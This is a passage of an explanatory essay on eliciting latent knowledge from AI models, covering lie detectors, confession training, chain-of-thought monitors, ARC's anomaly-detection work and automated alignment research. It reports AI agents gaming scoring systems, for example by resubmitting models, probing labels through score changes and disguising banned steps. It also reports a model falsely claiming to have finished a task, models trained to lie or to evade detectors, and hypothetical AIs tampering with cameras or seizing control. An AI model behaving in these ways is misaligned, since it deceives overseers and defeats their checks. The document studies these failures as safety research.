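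In three of the settings, the model already gives the right answer in slightly different circumstances, such as when the user seems harmless or supplies the password. Honesty training may work by extending that behaviour, but a human simulator has none to extend because it always says what people would believe. The secret instruction setting gives more reason for optimism, since Wang and colleagues had trained that model to deny the instruction and general honesty training still largely overcame the denial. But the original model could presumably already describe instructions in plain English, so it didn't have to translate an unfamiliar concept.

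Wang and colleagues also tested lie detection. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Quoting a model's statements back to it and asking whether they contained falsehoods scored 0.82 on average. Using an honesty-trained version of the model as the judge raised this to 0.88. Probes and adding noise to the activations both did worse than these simple methods.

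These scores mean little if the model believes what it says. A model trained to call the sky green may come to believe it, or may repeat the sentence without any belief about the sky. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that models trained to lie often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier results, good or bad, hard to interpret. They built 13 models that write out their reasoning and used this reasoning to verify the models' hidden beliefs.

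Wang and colleagues had worried about this for the password-locked model. When the model wrote the user's reply to one of its own wrong solutions, the simulated user called the solution wrong 77 percent of the time. But the simulated user also called 40 percent of the correct solutions wrong, so this is only partial evidence that the model recognised its mistakes.

A later study by Anthropic found cases where fine-tuned lie detectors barely beat prompted ones, and larger prompted models often beat both. According to the same study, a lie detector scores only what a model asserts. If the vault's AI describes its plan accurately but leaves out the step that replaces the camera feed, there may be no false statement to detect.

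### Confessions and training against a detector

OpenAI has tried rewarding models for admitting what they did wrong. In the "confessions" method that Manas Joglekar and others described in 2025, a model first answers a request, then reports on whether it followed its instructions. The reward for the report depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated loses no reward by admitting it.

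This removes one reason to hide misconduct, but someone still has to judge whether the confession is honest. A judge who can't tell that the model disabled a camera may give full marks to the report "I followed all the instructions." *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* also raises the concerns that confession training teaches only one kind of report and that a model may sincerely misdescribe its own actions.

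Developers could also reward models for passing a lie detector, which would build elicitation into RLHF itself. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that this reduces deception only when the detector catches a large share of lies, the KL penalty is strong, and training is off-policy, meaning that it uses responses the current model didn't produce. Otherwise the model may learn to evade the detector. Developers can measure the share of lies a detector catches only on lies they have already identified, so they would not know what share it catches when models lie about things developers can't check.

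### Facts that censored models suppress

Ordinary training may produce a different kind of dishonesty from the one researchers plant in models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. These models often state falsehoods or refuse to answer, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently know at least some of the facts.

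Casademunt and colleagues built the answer key by having GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored OpenAI model, answer each of 90 questions 20 times. They kept the more than 1,500 facts that appeared in at least three of the answers and that a second model verified.

With ten attempts at each question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 26 percent of these facts before fine-tuning on general honesty data and 73 percent after. That data contained nothing about the censored topics, so the extra facts must have come from what the model already knew.

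Some methods seemed to work mainly by making facts harder to conceal. Putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt was very effective, but random conversations also helped. Another successful method dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" corrects a "Chinese AI". Both methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, but no method removed every falsehood.

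User persona sampling, one of the best methods for uncovering planted secrets, made these models less honest. Researchers can discover which method suits which model when they have an answer key. But if the vault's evaluators lack one and get "the diamond is safe" from one method and "the diamond is gone" from another, they can't tell which to trust.

The censored models were also surprisingly good at spotting their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model one of its own responses and presented it as another model's work, the censored model judged it with accuracy close to GPT-4.1-mini's. Asking directly for a confession was less reliable. The smaller Qwen3 model confessed more often after truthful responses than after false ones.

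People can look these facts up, and the models probably learned them from text that states them plainly, so the right answer was already a likely continuation of some prompt. But if a vault's predictor discovers a new way to corrupt a camera, its training data may not contain any description of that method.

### An observer trained on questions with checkable answers

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* trains a model to answer questions about its own behaviour, and developers can check the answers by watching what the model does. It adds an "observer" role to the model, alongside the user and the assistant. The observer shares the assistant's parameters and can access the computation behind the assistant's replies, but it is trained only to be accurate about the assistant.

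Training uses four kinds of question:

1. The observer reads a user's message and predicts something about the assistant's reply. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the questions and answers after seeing five sampled replies.
2. The observer reads a conversation in which a hidden instruction gave the assistant some trait, such as talking like a pirate, and has to explain the behaviour.
3. The researchers change the assistant's input, and the observer estimates the probability that the assistant will behave in a certain way. Its reward depends on the squared difference between this estimate and the observed frequency. If the assistant flatters the user in 7 of 10 samples, an answer of 70 percent gets the best reward, and 50 percent is worse by 0.04.
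4. The observer chooses which of several descriptions fits the assistant's future reply. The wrong options come from replies by four other models.

The first two use ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, while the others use reinforcement learning and let the observer reason first. Additional training keeps the assistant close to its original behaviour.

The researchers tested the observer on five problems that were not in its training. It had to tell whether the assistant had changed its opinion to please a user, lied because a question seemed dangerous, tried to cheat on a coding task, falsely claimed to be human or to have run code, or let its values influence a numerical estimate.

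| Method, without written reasoning | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, with the assistant answering about itself | 0.877 |
| Honesty training | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Follow-up question to the original assistant | 0.776 |

Sharing parameters with the assistant seems to matter, since two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. Training the observer also made the assistant reveal more, or at least made it easier to question. Asking the retrained assistant follow-up questions scored 0.892, up from 0.776 before retraining.

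The lead over honesty training is modest, and it narrows when a suitable prompt raises honesty training's score to 0.884. All the main results are for one model, Qwen3.6-27B, and some of the test sets are small, with 40 cases for cheating on code and 146 for lying under harm pressure. When the observer wrote out its reasoning before giving a probability, its mean score fell to 0.823, about the same as the 0.822 of GLM-5.3, a much larger model that read the transcripts. The researchers suspect that much of the drop comes from having to state a single rough percentage, which carries less information than the probabilities the model assigns internally.

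Each training question has an answer that somebody can observe. Developers can change the prompt and rerun the assistant to find out whether it would still agree if the user held the opposite view. Rerunning the predictor won't show them where the diamond is, because it will only produce another forecast of the footage. These experiments don't test whether an observer trained on questions about behaviour would also report honestly on hidden facts about the world. They also don't settle whether the observer reports the assistant's internal states or has only learned to predict what the assistant does.

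The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because this could teach the assistant to evade the observer. This advice seriously restricts how RLHF, debate and constitutional AI could use the observer, since they all turn judgements into rewards. An auditor could still use the observer to check a finished model.

### Reading the chain of thought

Many models now write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. Suppose a model writes that it will make a program return the expected answers for two inputs because the tests check only those two. Anyone who reads this can catch the cheating, even if the finished code looks normal.

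Chains of thought can reveal cheating that isn't visible in a model's actions, according to research reviewed in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*. But they often leave out what drove an answer and can contain misleading justifications. Monitors also become less reliable when agents know they are being monitored. OpenAI said in 2026 that chains of thought appear to be getting harder to monitor as models become more capable.

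Reasoning made little difference in two of the experiments on honesty. Wang and colleagues found that a lie detector did only marginally better when it was shown the model's reasoning. Casademunt and colleagues found that letting the Qwen3 models reason did not significantly change how honest they were.

A chain of thought is probably most informative when the model can't do the task without it. If a model has to write down the steps of a theft to plan it, a monitor can read them. A model that can recognise a doctored image without writing out its reasoning may not write anything about how it did so. The vault's predictor doesn't need to write anything to make its forecasts. Developers could train it to explain them, but if they rewarded explanations that people found convincing, they would again risk getting a human simulator.

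This also limits how far researchers can use chains of thought as ground truth about what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues used written reasoning to confirm their models' beliefs, which is sensible as long as the reasoning reflects those beliefs. If a future model's written reasoning didn't match its internal computation, this method would misidentify what the model believes.

### ARC's theoretical work since 2021

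Christiano and colleagues published the results of their prize contest in March 2022, when the problem was still unsolved. In November 2022, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* described an approach that might require less translation between the predictor's concepts and people's.

This approach checks whether the predictor forecasts a diamond on screen for the usual reason. Developers would collect many cases where they are confident that nobody tampered with the cameras, then explain why the predictor forecasts a diamond in those cases. That explanation should involve the diamond staying in the vault. If a new plan produces the same footage by doctoring the camera feed, the usual explanation no longer applies, and developers can reject the plan without needing a reporter that understands the word "diamond".

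David Matolcsi, who worked on ARC's theory for a little more than a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) why he became sceptical. One of his worries is that harmless events can also be unusual. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond, and the vault's AI defeats them with its own swarm. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never came up in the trusted cases. A detector strict enough to flag camera tampering might flag this too. Matolcsi feared that even an unfamiliar type of drill could set off false alarms.

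ARC's proposed answer relies on the contradictions that half-finished tampering tends to leave. Suppose a plan doctors two cameras and lets a thief take the diamond. Given only the steps that doctor the first camera, the predictor will forecast a diamond on one screen and an empty pedestal on the other. If the plan instead protects the diamond, removing half the steps might let the thief succeed, but the cameras should still agree.

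Matolcsi thinks this is clever but sees several problems. A plan with 30 steps has about a billion possible subsets, though a good search might not need to try them all. An AI could hire someone to doctor both cameras, and removing that one step would leave no contradiction. The test could also reject an honest plan. If a robber tries to doctor both cameras and the AI defends them, removing half of the defence makes the cameras disagree. More fundamentally, he says nobody at ARC had anything close to a working algorithm for detecting these anomalies.

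ARC then chose a more concrete target. *Competing with sampling* describes ARC's aim in 2025 as learning more about a network's outputs than one could by running it on random inputs. This could help detect rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, 1,000 random tests will miss the problem 99.9 percent of the time. A calculation based on the model's parameters might reveal the risk without finding an input that causes the failure.

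The central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any network architecture and level of precision, some calculation of this kind does at least as well as sampling, averaged over networks with random parameters. ARC has an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of layered network. Given the parameters θ, it estimates

E[f_θ(x)], where x follows a standard normal distribution,

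which is the network's average output over random inputs. On average over random parameters, it does this more efficiently than sampling.

A trained model is harder because its parameters aren't random, and training may have shaped them to produce answers that merely look good to people. ARC plans to watch training, record structure as it appears in the model, and use this to improve the estimate. An ARC researcher, speaking only for himself, describes anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan that is "mostly on the back burner", and says he can't explain how it would work.

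The plan also needs a mathematical definition of the outcomes to avoid or reward, and he says ARC has recently spent very little time on this. A good definition would have to distinguish making the world better from making users think it is better, which parallels the difference between the direct translator and the human simulator.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano announced his return as ARC's executive director and described two bets behind its work. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely true. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

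If ARC could explain why a model's answers are accurate in training, it could predict when they would stop being accurate. For example, a model might answer accurately only when it believes it is being trained. ARC can't yet produce explanations as good as it wants, even for the simplest trained networks.

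## Whether the dependency is as central as claimed

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) since 2021 and still has no method that would work for every model. How much this matters depends on whether developers can build safe AI without one. Christiano and colleagues thought it would be risky to try. They also made the bolder claim that ELK might contain most of the difficulty of alignment.

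### From honest answers to a safe reward

Suppose a method could get honest answers from any model, however training had shaped it. Christiano and colleagues believe developers could then build a reward that would be safe for an AI to maximise. They illustrate this with an AI called Cakey, which learns by baking cakes and getting a score out of 10 for how delicious they are. Once Cakey is clever enough, it stages a coup and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 for the rest of time. Developers would like to have Cakey's knowledge without training anything to pursue high scores for cakes. The plan has four steps:

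1. Use imitative generalization and amplification to search for instructions that would let people, with AI help, bake cakes as good as Cakey's.
2. The best instructions may include a model of the world that nobody can read. Use ELK to connect it to things people care about, such as whether someone is alive.
3. Have people score predicted futures with this help, favouring futures in which humans are safe and can still decide later what they want.
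4. Train a reward model on the scores, and use it to train a new AI.

Christiano and colleagues thought much of the difficulty was in the second step, though they described the whole plan as rough. Amplification may depend on ELK, but ARC's plan for using ELK also depends on amplification.

Narrow elicitation covers only plain questions, so it seems too limited for scoring futures. "Would this be a good future?" isn't a plain question, and people today may lack the concepts to answer it. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose a chain of delegation. A person compares the different people they might be tomorrow, depending on what the AI does today. For example, they might be safe and fed if the AI locks the door, but have missed a meal if it doesn't. They can ask the AI whether each future is really as it appears on camera, then choose the future self, H₁, whom they would rather trust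 with later decisions. H₁ chooses H₂ in the same way, H₂ chooses H₃, and so on. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

The AI mostly has to keep people safe and hold on to resources they can use once they have decided what they want, so it doesn't have to work out in any detail what that last person will value.

A long chain of choices can go wrong through small errors. If each choice had a 0.1 percent chance of going astray and nobody corrected mistakes, a chain of 1,000 choices would succeed about 37 percent of the time. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already take it in ordinary life, where today's choices affect who they become tomorrow.

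Manipulation, such as an advertisement that slowly changes a viewer's values, is harder to dismiss. Christiano and colleagues suggest consulting all the future selves the viewer might have become after watching different advertisements. If one advertisement made the viewer devoted to paperclips, nearly all the other selves would dislike a world full of them, so the devoted self would have little influence. This proposal does not rely on ELK, but they were unsure whether it was viable.

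Even a perfect reward wouldn't guarantee a safe AI. A model might behave well in training only because this helps it get deployed, then pursue a different goal. Christiano and colleagues expect techniques that solve ELK to help with such models, because both problems require a reason for training to favour an honest policy over a dishonest one with the same loss. The problems do share that requirement, but a penalty that favours an honest reporter might be of little use in predicting what a capable agent will do once it has a chance to act, and nobody can test the connection until such a penalty exists.

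ARC therefore claims that ELK might be enough when combined with imitative generalization, amplification, a workable scheme for delegation and a defence against manipulation. That is an important role for one problem, but a lot of other research would still be needed.

### Two ways to be optimistic

In 2021, Christiano gave about even odds that a worst-case solution to ELK exists, and a 25 percent chance of progress within a year that would qualitatively change ARC's picture. His co-authors had different views but, according to the report, were optimistic about significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard.

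There may be no worst-case solution, and developers might not need one. According to Christiano and colleagues, people who expect alignment to work out in practice seem to believe one of two things:

- **ELK will turn out to be easy, even for very intelligent AIs.** Models trained on questions that people can answer might go on answering honestly when the questions get harder, or researchers might learn to read what models know.
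- **Weaker AIs can solve the problem first.** ELK might be hard for superintelligent systems, but developers could train weaker ones using debate or similar methods, then have them do the remaining alignment research.

Christiano and colleagues had met nobody who both expected ELK to remain a problem and thought that would be fine. If ELK remained a problem, people would, for example, be letting AIs build a complicated factory in Tanzania without knowing whether it makes tiny drones designed to kill everyone.

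Some developers could avoid the problem by spending more on systems whose plans people can follow, or by rewarding only results that a machine can check. Debate might also draw out enough of what a model knows without a separate reporter. These options could cover many uses of AI, but for systems that choose plans nobody can follow or check, optimism seems to require one of the two beliefs on the list.

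### Learning from a weaker teacher

Researchers can partly test whether good behaviour generalises beyond what supervisors can judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) proposed a test in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a larger one for an AI that surpasses people. Researchers train the large model on the small model's labels, then check whether it outperforms the small model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that strong pretrained models naturally generalise beyond their weak supervisors.

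The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct labels − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 70 percent, and the student would have scored 80 percent if trained on correct labels, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

A student can outperform its teacher because it already has knowledge from pretraining. It may already have a concept of a correct program, for example, and learn that concept from the labels more easily than it learns the teacher's scattered mistakes. Marko Medvedev and others proved in 2025 that weak-to-strong generalisation can occur even in random feature networks, very simple models where training adjusts only the final layer. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites their proof as part of a growing body of theory.

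The same reasoning shows how the method could fail. If the teacher's mistakes follow a simple pattern, the student can learn that pattern and simulate its teacher. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that some weak labels harm the student. They trained a classifier to identify questions the strong model could answer alone, then used the model's own answers as labels for those questions. This consistently beat competing methods on three benchmarks. Internal coherence maximisation, the consistency search developed by Wen and colleagues, goes further and uses no weak labels.

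In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task where a model judges which of two chat responses people would prefer. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. The best method reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

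| Method | What it uses besides the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Best method tuned by people | Varied between the four methods tried | 0.23 |
| Consistency probe | A "truth" direction in the student's activations, and whether its answers agree when the options swap places | 0.93 |
| Label correction | The student's own preferences, and an estimate of when the teacher is wrong | 0.78 |
| Example selection | Whether a label fits the way the student groups similar examples | 0.75 |
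| Confident examples first | The teacher's confidence in each label | 0.68 |

All the agents' methods in the table except the last draw on what the strong model already represents. This makes them a kind of elicitation, so their success doesn't show that honesty generalises without elicitation.

The agents could also submit predictions to a scoring system as often as they liked and use the test results to select methods, which nobody supervising a superhuman AI could do. Some agents trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label. Wen, Qiu and colleagues hadn't predicted these tricks, and their patches didn't stop the agents from finding new ones.

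The best method carried over to maths and programming tasks that the agents hadn't worked on. Another method worked on maths but failed on programming, where it relied on abilities the student mostly lacked. When the researchers tried the label-correction method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by only 0.5 points, which could have been noise. They suspect they had elicited the larger model's preferences poorly, so a better attempt might still work.

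An average score can also hide the mistakes that matter most. If a teacher is right 80 percent of the time and training on correct labels would get the student to 100 percent, a PGR of 0.97 means the student is right 99.4 percent of the time. That is excellent for choosing chat responses, but the remaining 0.6 percent could include every case where someone has tampered with the vault's camera. A search for highly rated plans would then tend to find those cases.

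*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic problem. Suppose developers want an AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They can't reliably grade such designs, so they train the AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that this skill transfers. If those tests don't measure honesty, the AI may become very good at predicting the wrong thing. Developers also can't measure the transfer directly, because they can't reliably grade the designs. They would need a theory that predicts how models generalise, or a better way to grade the designs.

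The evidence gives some support to the hope that ELK will be easy. Strong models can learn much that their supervisors don't know, and honesty training has carried over to new settings where researchers knew the answers. But these models handled questions that people could answer, using concepts that people share. The vault example is worrying because its predictor may lack those concepts, or may have learned a useful model of what people fail to notice.

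### Letting weaker systems do the research

The other hope depends on developers getting trustworthy research out of systems that are still weak enough to supervise, so ELK doesn't have to be easy for every future AI.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods and sharing results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

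The agents tried to raise a score based on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method had closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

They combined these figures using a geometric mean, which lowers the score of a method that does poorly on any benchmark. A method that closes 40 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 percent on another scores 20 percent, but if it closes none of the gap on the second, it scores zero.

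For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods usually did well in longer audits too, where another AI tries to draw out bad behaviour over several turns, and they worked on larger models.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three, no human idea both improved the score and passed a check for lost capabilities. On the other four, the agents averaged 8.6 hours. But the people had at most eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

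A separate trial was closer to what optimists have in mind, because the AI researcher was slightly weaker than the model it was improving. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only a small part of its alignment-related training. After Sonnet 5 had worked for about 60 hours and made more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full training. Sonnet 5's best solution used only about 2,400 examples. The audit covered only the ten behaviours, but the result is evidence that a weaker AI can help align a stronger one.

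All these tasks had answers that somebody could check, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. They contrast these failures with ELK, where supervision is hard. Even the deception tests depend on comparing what a model says without pressure with what it says under pressure. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, although a post about the same work has the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

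Cheating shows why a reliable score matters. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping that random variation would raise its score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a banned step so that the reviewer would miss it. None of the results that Chen and colleagues reported as best methods came from cheating. They warn, though, that these agents weren't trying hard to escape detection. The count also includes only cheating that the monitor caught.

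#### Research that nobody can easily grade

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think automated alignment research could produce dangerously misleading conclusions even if no agent intends to sabotage it. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI helps people assess the next. The result is an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't secretly pursuing its own goal. If that estimate is too high, developers may deploy a dangerous system.

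Many parts of this work lack clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors in judging them. One such part is deciding whether an experiment on a small model is evidence about a much larger one. Agents trained for human approval, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss, and may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give as one example an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested.

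Correct results can also mislead if people treat them as independent when they share an assumption. Suppose a model initially has a 50 percent chance of scheming, and ten papers, none containing a mistake, each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose they all depend on one assumption about how models behave, which still has a 10 percent chance of being false, and that the papers are worthless if it is. The probability is then about 5 percent, roughly 50 times higher.

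Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to handle such correlations. Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate, co-wrote the paper, so the criticism doesn't come from someone hostile to the method.

Other sciences have recovered from shared errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an invisible medium carried light, until experiments and a better theory led them to drop the idea. Alignment researchers may not have that chance, because they might discover their mistake only by deploying a misaligned AI.

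Elicitation would help with some of these problems. If an agent knows that its experiment is flawed but presents the result as sound, an honest answer to a plain question would expose the flaw. This concern is realistic, as Bowkis and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29 percent of samples. But if the agent shares a false assumption with its reviewers, it can answer every question honestly and still mislead them. The plan to hand over research therefore needs elicitation to address some risks and better research methods to address others.

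It may still be a good plan. Developers need honest reports only from systems capable enough to do useful alignment research, and those systems may be much easier to question than a superintelligence. Nobody knows how capable a system must be to do that research.

To study the gap between crisp tasks and hard ones, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using problems that specialists can grade but ordinary reviewers can't, or asking agents to continue research projects whose results appeared after the agents' training data ended. A method that helps non-specialists reach the specialists' verdict would be promising, but it would still need to work later, when no specialist knows the answer.

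### The charge that ELK is too narrow

Some critics think research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) addresses the wrong problem. They see ELK as a narrow puzzle with a growing number of special cases, which lets researchers make apparent progress while avoiding the main danger. They argue that a clever enough AI can get around any arrangement people devise. They also ask how trusting the AI's answer about a plan differs from trusting the AI.

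ARC's goal is a training method that gives people a reason to expect an honest reporter, whatever the rest of the model is like. It isn't proposing to ask an arbitrary AI whether it is lying and believe the reply. This answers the complaint about trust, but it doesn't show that ARC can find such a method. Defenders also point out that the diagrams and toy cases make the argument concrete, and that much of the report's length comes from explaining why simple strategies fail.

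Christiano and colleagues agree that ELK is much narrower than alignment. They leave aside the complexity and inconsistency of human values, the incentives of powerful AIs, and the theory of how a rational agent should make decisions. They think researchers will understand these problems better once a concrete task requires a solution. Adam Shimi raised the opposing concern in the title of a February 2022 post, *Is ELK enough?*, and Nate Soares has complained more generally that plans for alignment miss the hard part.

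Honest answers may not be enough. In the SmartVault, the search proposes plans and waits for people to approve one, so an honest reporter would let them reject any plan that loses the diamond. But if every plan the search finds would lose the diamond, people would learn this from the reporter and still not know how to protect it. And if the system acted continuously, making thousands of decisions an hour, honest answers would help only if somebody asked the right question in time and could still stop the system.

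These examples count against the claim that ELK is sufficient. They have little bearing on whether RLHF, amplification, debate and constitutional AI need it, since a training method can need other things besides honest reports. To reject the dependency, a critic has to show that evaluators can judge a capable model's work without knowing what the model knows, or that finding out what it knows will be easy.

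### Whether models have beliefs to report

A more basic doubt is whether a model knows anything definite. ELK assumes that it does, so that the model's answer can either match what it knows or fail to. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) examines whether language models have beliefs at all.

Suppose a language model answers "safe" when a doctor asks about a drug and "dangerous" when a worried parent asks. It might believe one answer and hide that belief from one of them. Or it might have learned how different conversations tend to go, with nothing in its computation that determines which answer it believes. An honest reporter would then have no belief to report, and a researcher who seemed to find one with a probe might be measuring only how the model responds to one kind of prompt.

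ARC replies by pointing to clear cases. If a system predicts a vault's footage correctly by relying on the fact that the diamond has been replaced with a fake, but reports that the original is still there, people don't need a theory of belief to see that something has gone wrong. Christiano and colleagues said it would already be significant progress if future methods failed only in cases where people could seriously argue about what the model knew.

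This is a good defence of the counterexamples, because whoever invents a case can stipulate what happens inside the predictor. It helps less with real language models, partly because researchers can't stipulate what a trained network represents. Language models also learn to track something different. A vault predictor gets a lower loss by tracking the diamond, because the diamond affects the footage, whereas a model trained on text gets a lower loss by tracking what people write, including their errors and lies. It may represent both the truth about a drug and what a worried parent's website would say about it, with no particular reason to call either one its belief.

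Doubt about whether models have beliefs probably weakens as models do more tasks whose success depends on the facts. If a model has to plan around a broken camera to complete a task, and does so reliably, it makes sense to say that it knows the camera is broken. These are also the cases where unreported knowledge could do the most harm. If a model has no settled view, elicitation can't recover one, but the model also isn't withholding information its evaluators need. Uncertainty about belief therefore limits how widely the argument for dependence applies and makes experiments harder to interpret, but a model could still know something its evaluators need and not report it.

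### What a counterexample proves

Much of ARC's case rests on counterexamples, which show that a method can fail but not how often. A reporter trained on people's answers might become a human simulator in half of all networks or in one in a million, and ARC would reject the training method in either case.

Christiano and colleagues give two more reasons for this strict standard, besides the speed of working on paper and the fear that methods will fail once models surpass people. The standard might make a solution easier to find, because it rules out more ideas. They also argue that simple test cases are a fair test. A predictor that reasons with a Bayes net is unrealistic, but it would be odd if a method produced honest reporters for messy real networks and failed on such a simple one.

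That last argument is less convincing than the others. A method could work on real networks because of a feature they happen to have. For example, gradient descent might usually build networks in which concepts like "diamond" are easy to find, unlike in a Bayes net that models the world as atoms. An engineer would be happy to rely on that feature if it held in every network tested. ARC would correctly call this an empirical contingency, but most of the technology people depend on works because of empirical contingencies.

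How much a rare failure matters also depends on how plans are selected. Suppose a reporter catches 99 percent of the plans that tamper with the vault's camera, missing the rest at random, and people rate tampering plans higher than any honest one. If the search finds one tampering plan, the chance that it gets past the reporter is 1 percent. If the search finds 50, the chance that at least one gets through is 39 percent, and with 500 it is over 99 percent. If any get through, the system will execute one of them. A low average failure rate is therefore little reassurance when a powerful search is looking for high scores, and it makes sense to consider the worst case.

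But most of ARC's counterexamples concern which reporter training will produce. Gradient descent selects for low loss, not for dishonesty as such. If an honest reporter and a human simulator have the same loss, the other tendencies of gradient descent determine which one training produces, and those might favour honesty strongly, weakly or not at all. In this case developers need to know how likely failure is, and a story about an imagined predictor with 10 trillion variables provides very little information about that.

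The distinction is less sharp if the labels contain mistakes that a reporter can learn, because training then favours a simulator. Small risks also accumulate with repeated use. If each new generation of AI had an independent 2 percent chance of ending up with a dishonest reporter, the chance of at least one in 20 generations would be 33 percent. But the failures might not be independent. A method could work for 15 generations because their concepts resemble ours, then fail for every later model, and ARC worries most about this possibility.

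Developers could estimate these risks by training many reporters on different networks and counting how many answer dishonestly. They can do this now for models that people understand well enough to check. A low count would strengthen the case for relying on honesty to generalise, and a high one would show that the failures in ARC's counterexamples are common. Developers would still have to assume that the next network resembles the ones they tested in order to apply either result to a vault that uses physics nobody knows.
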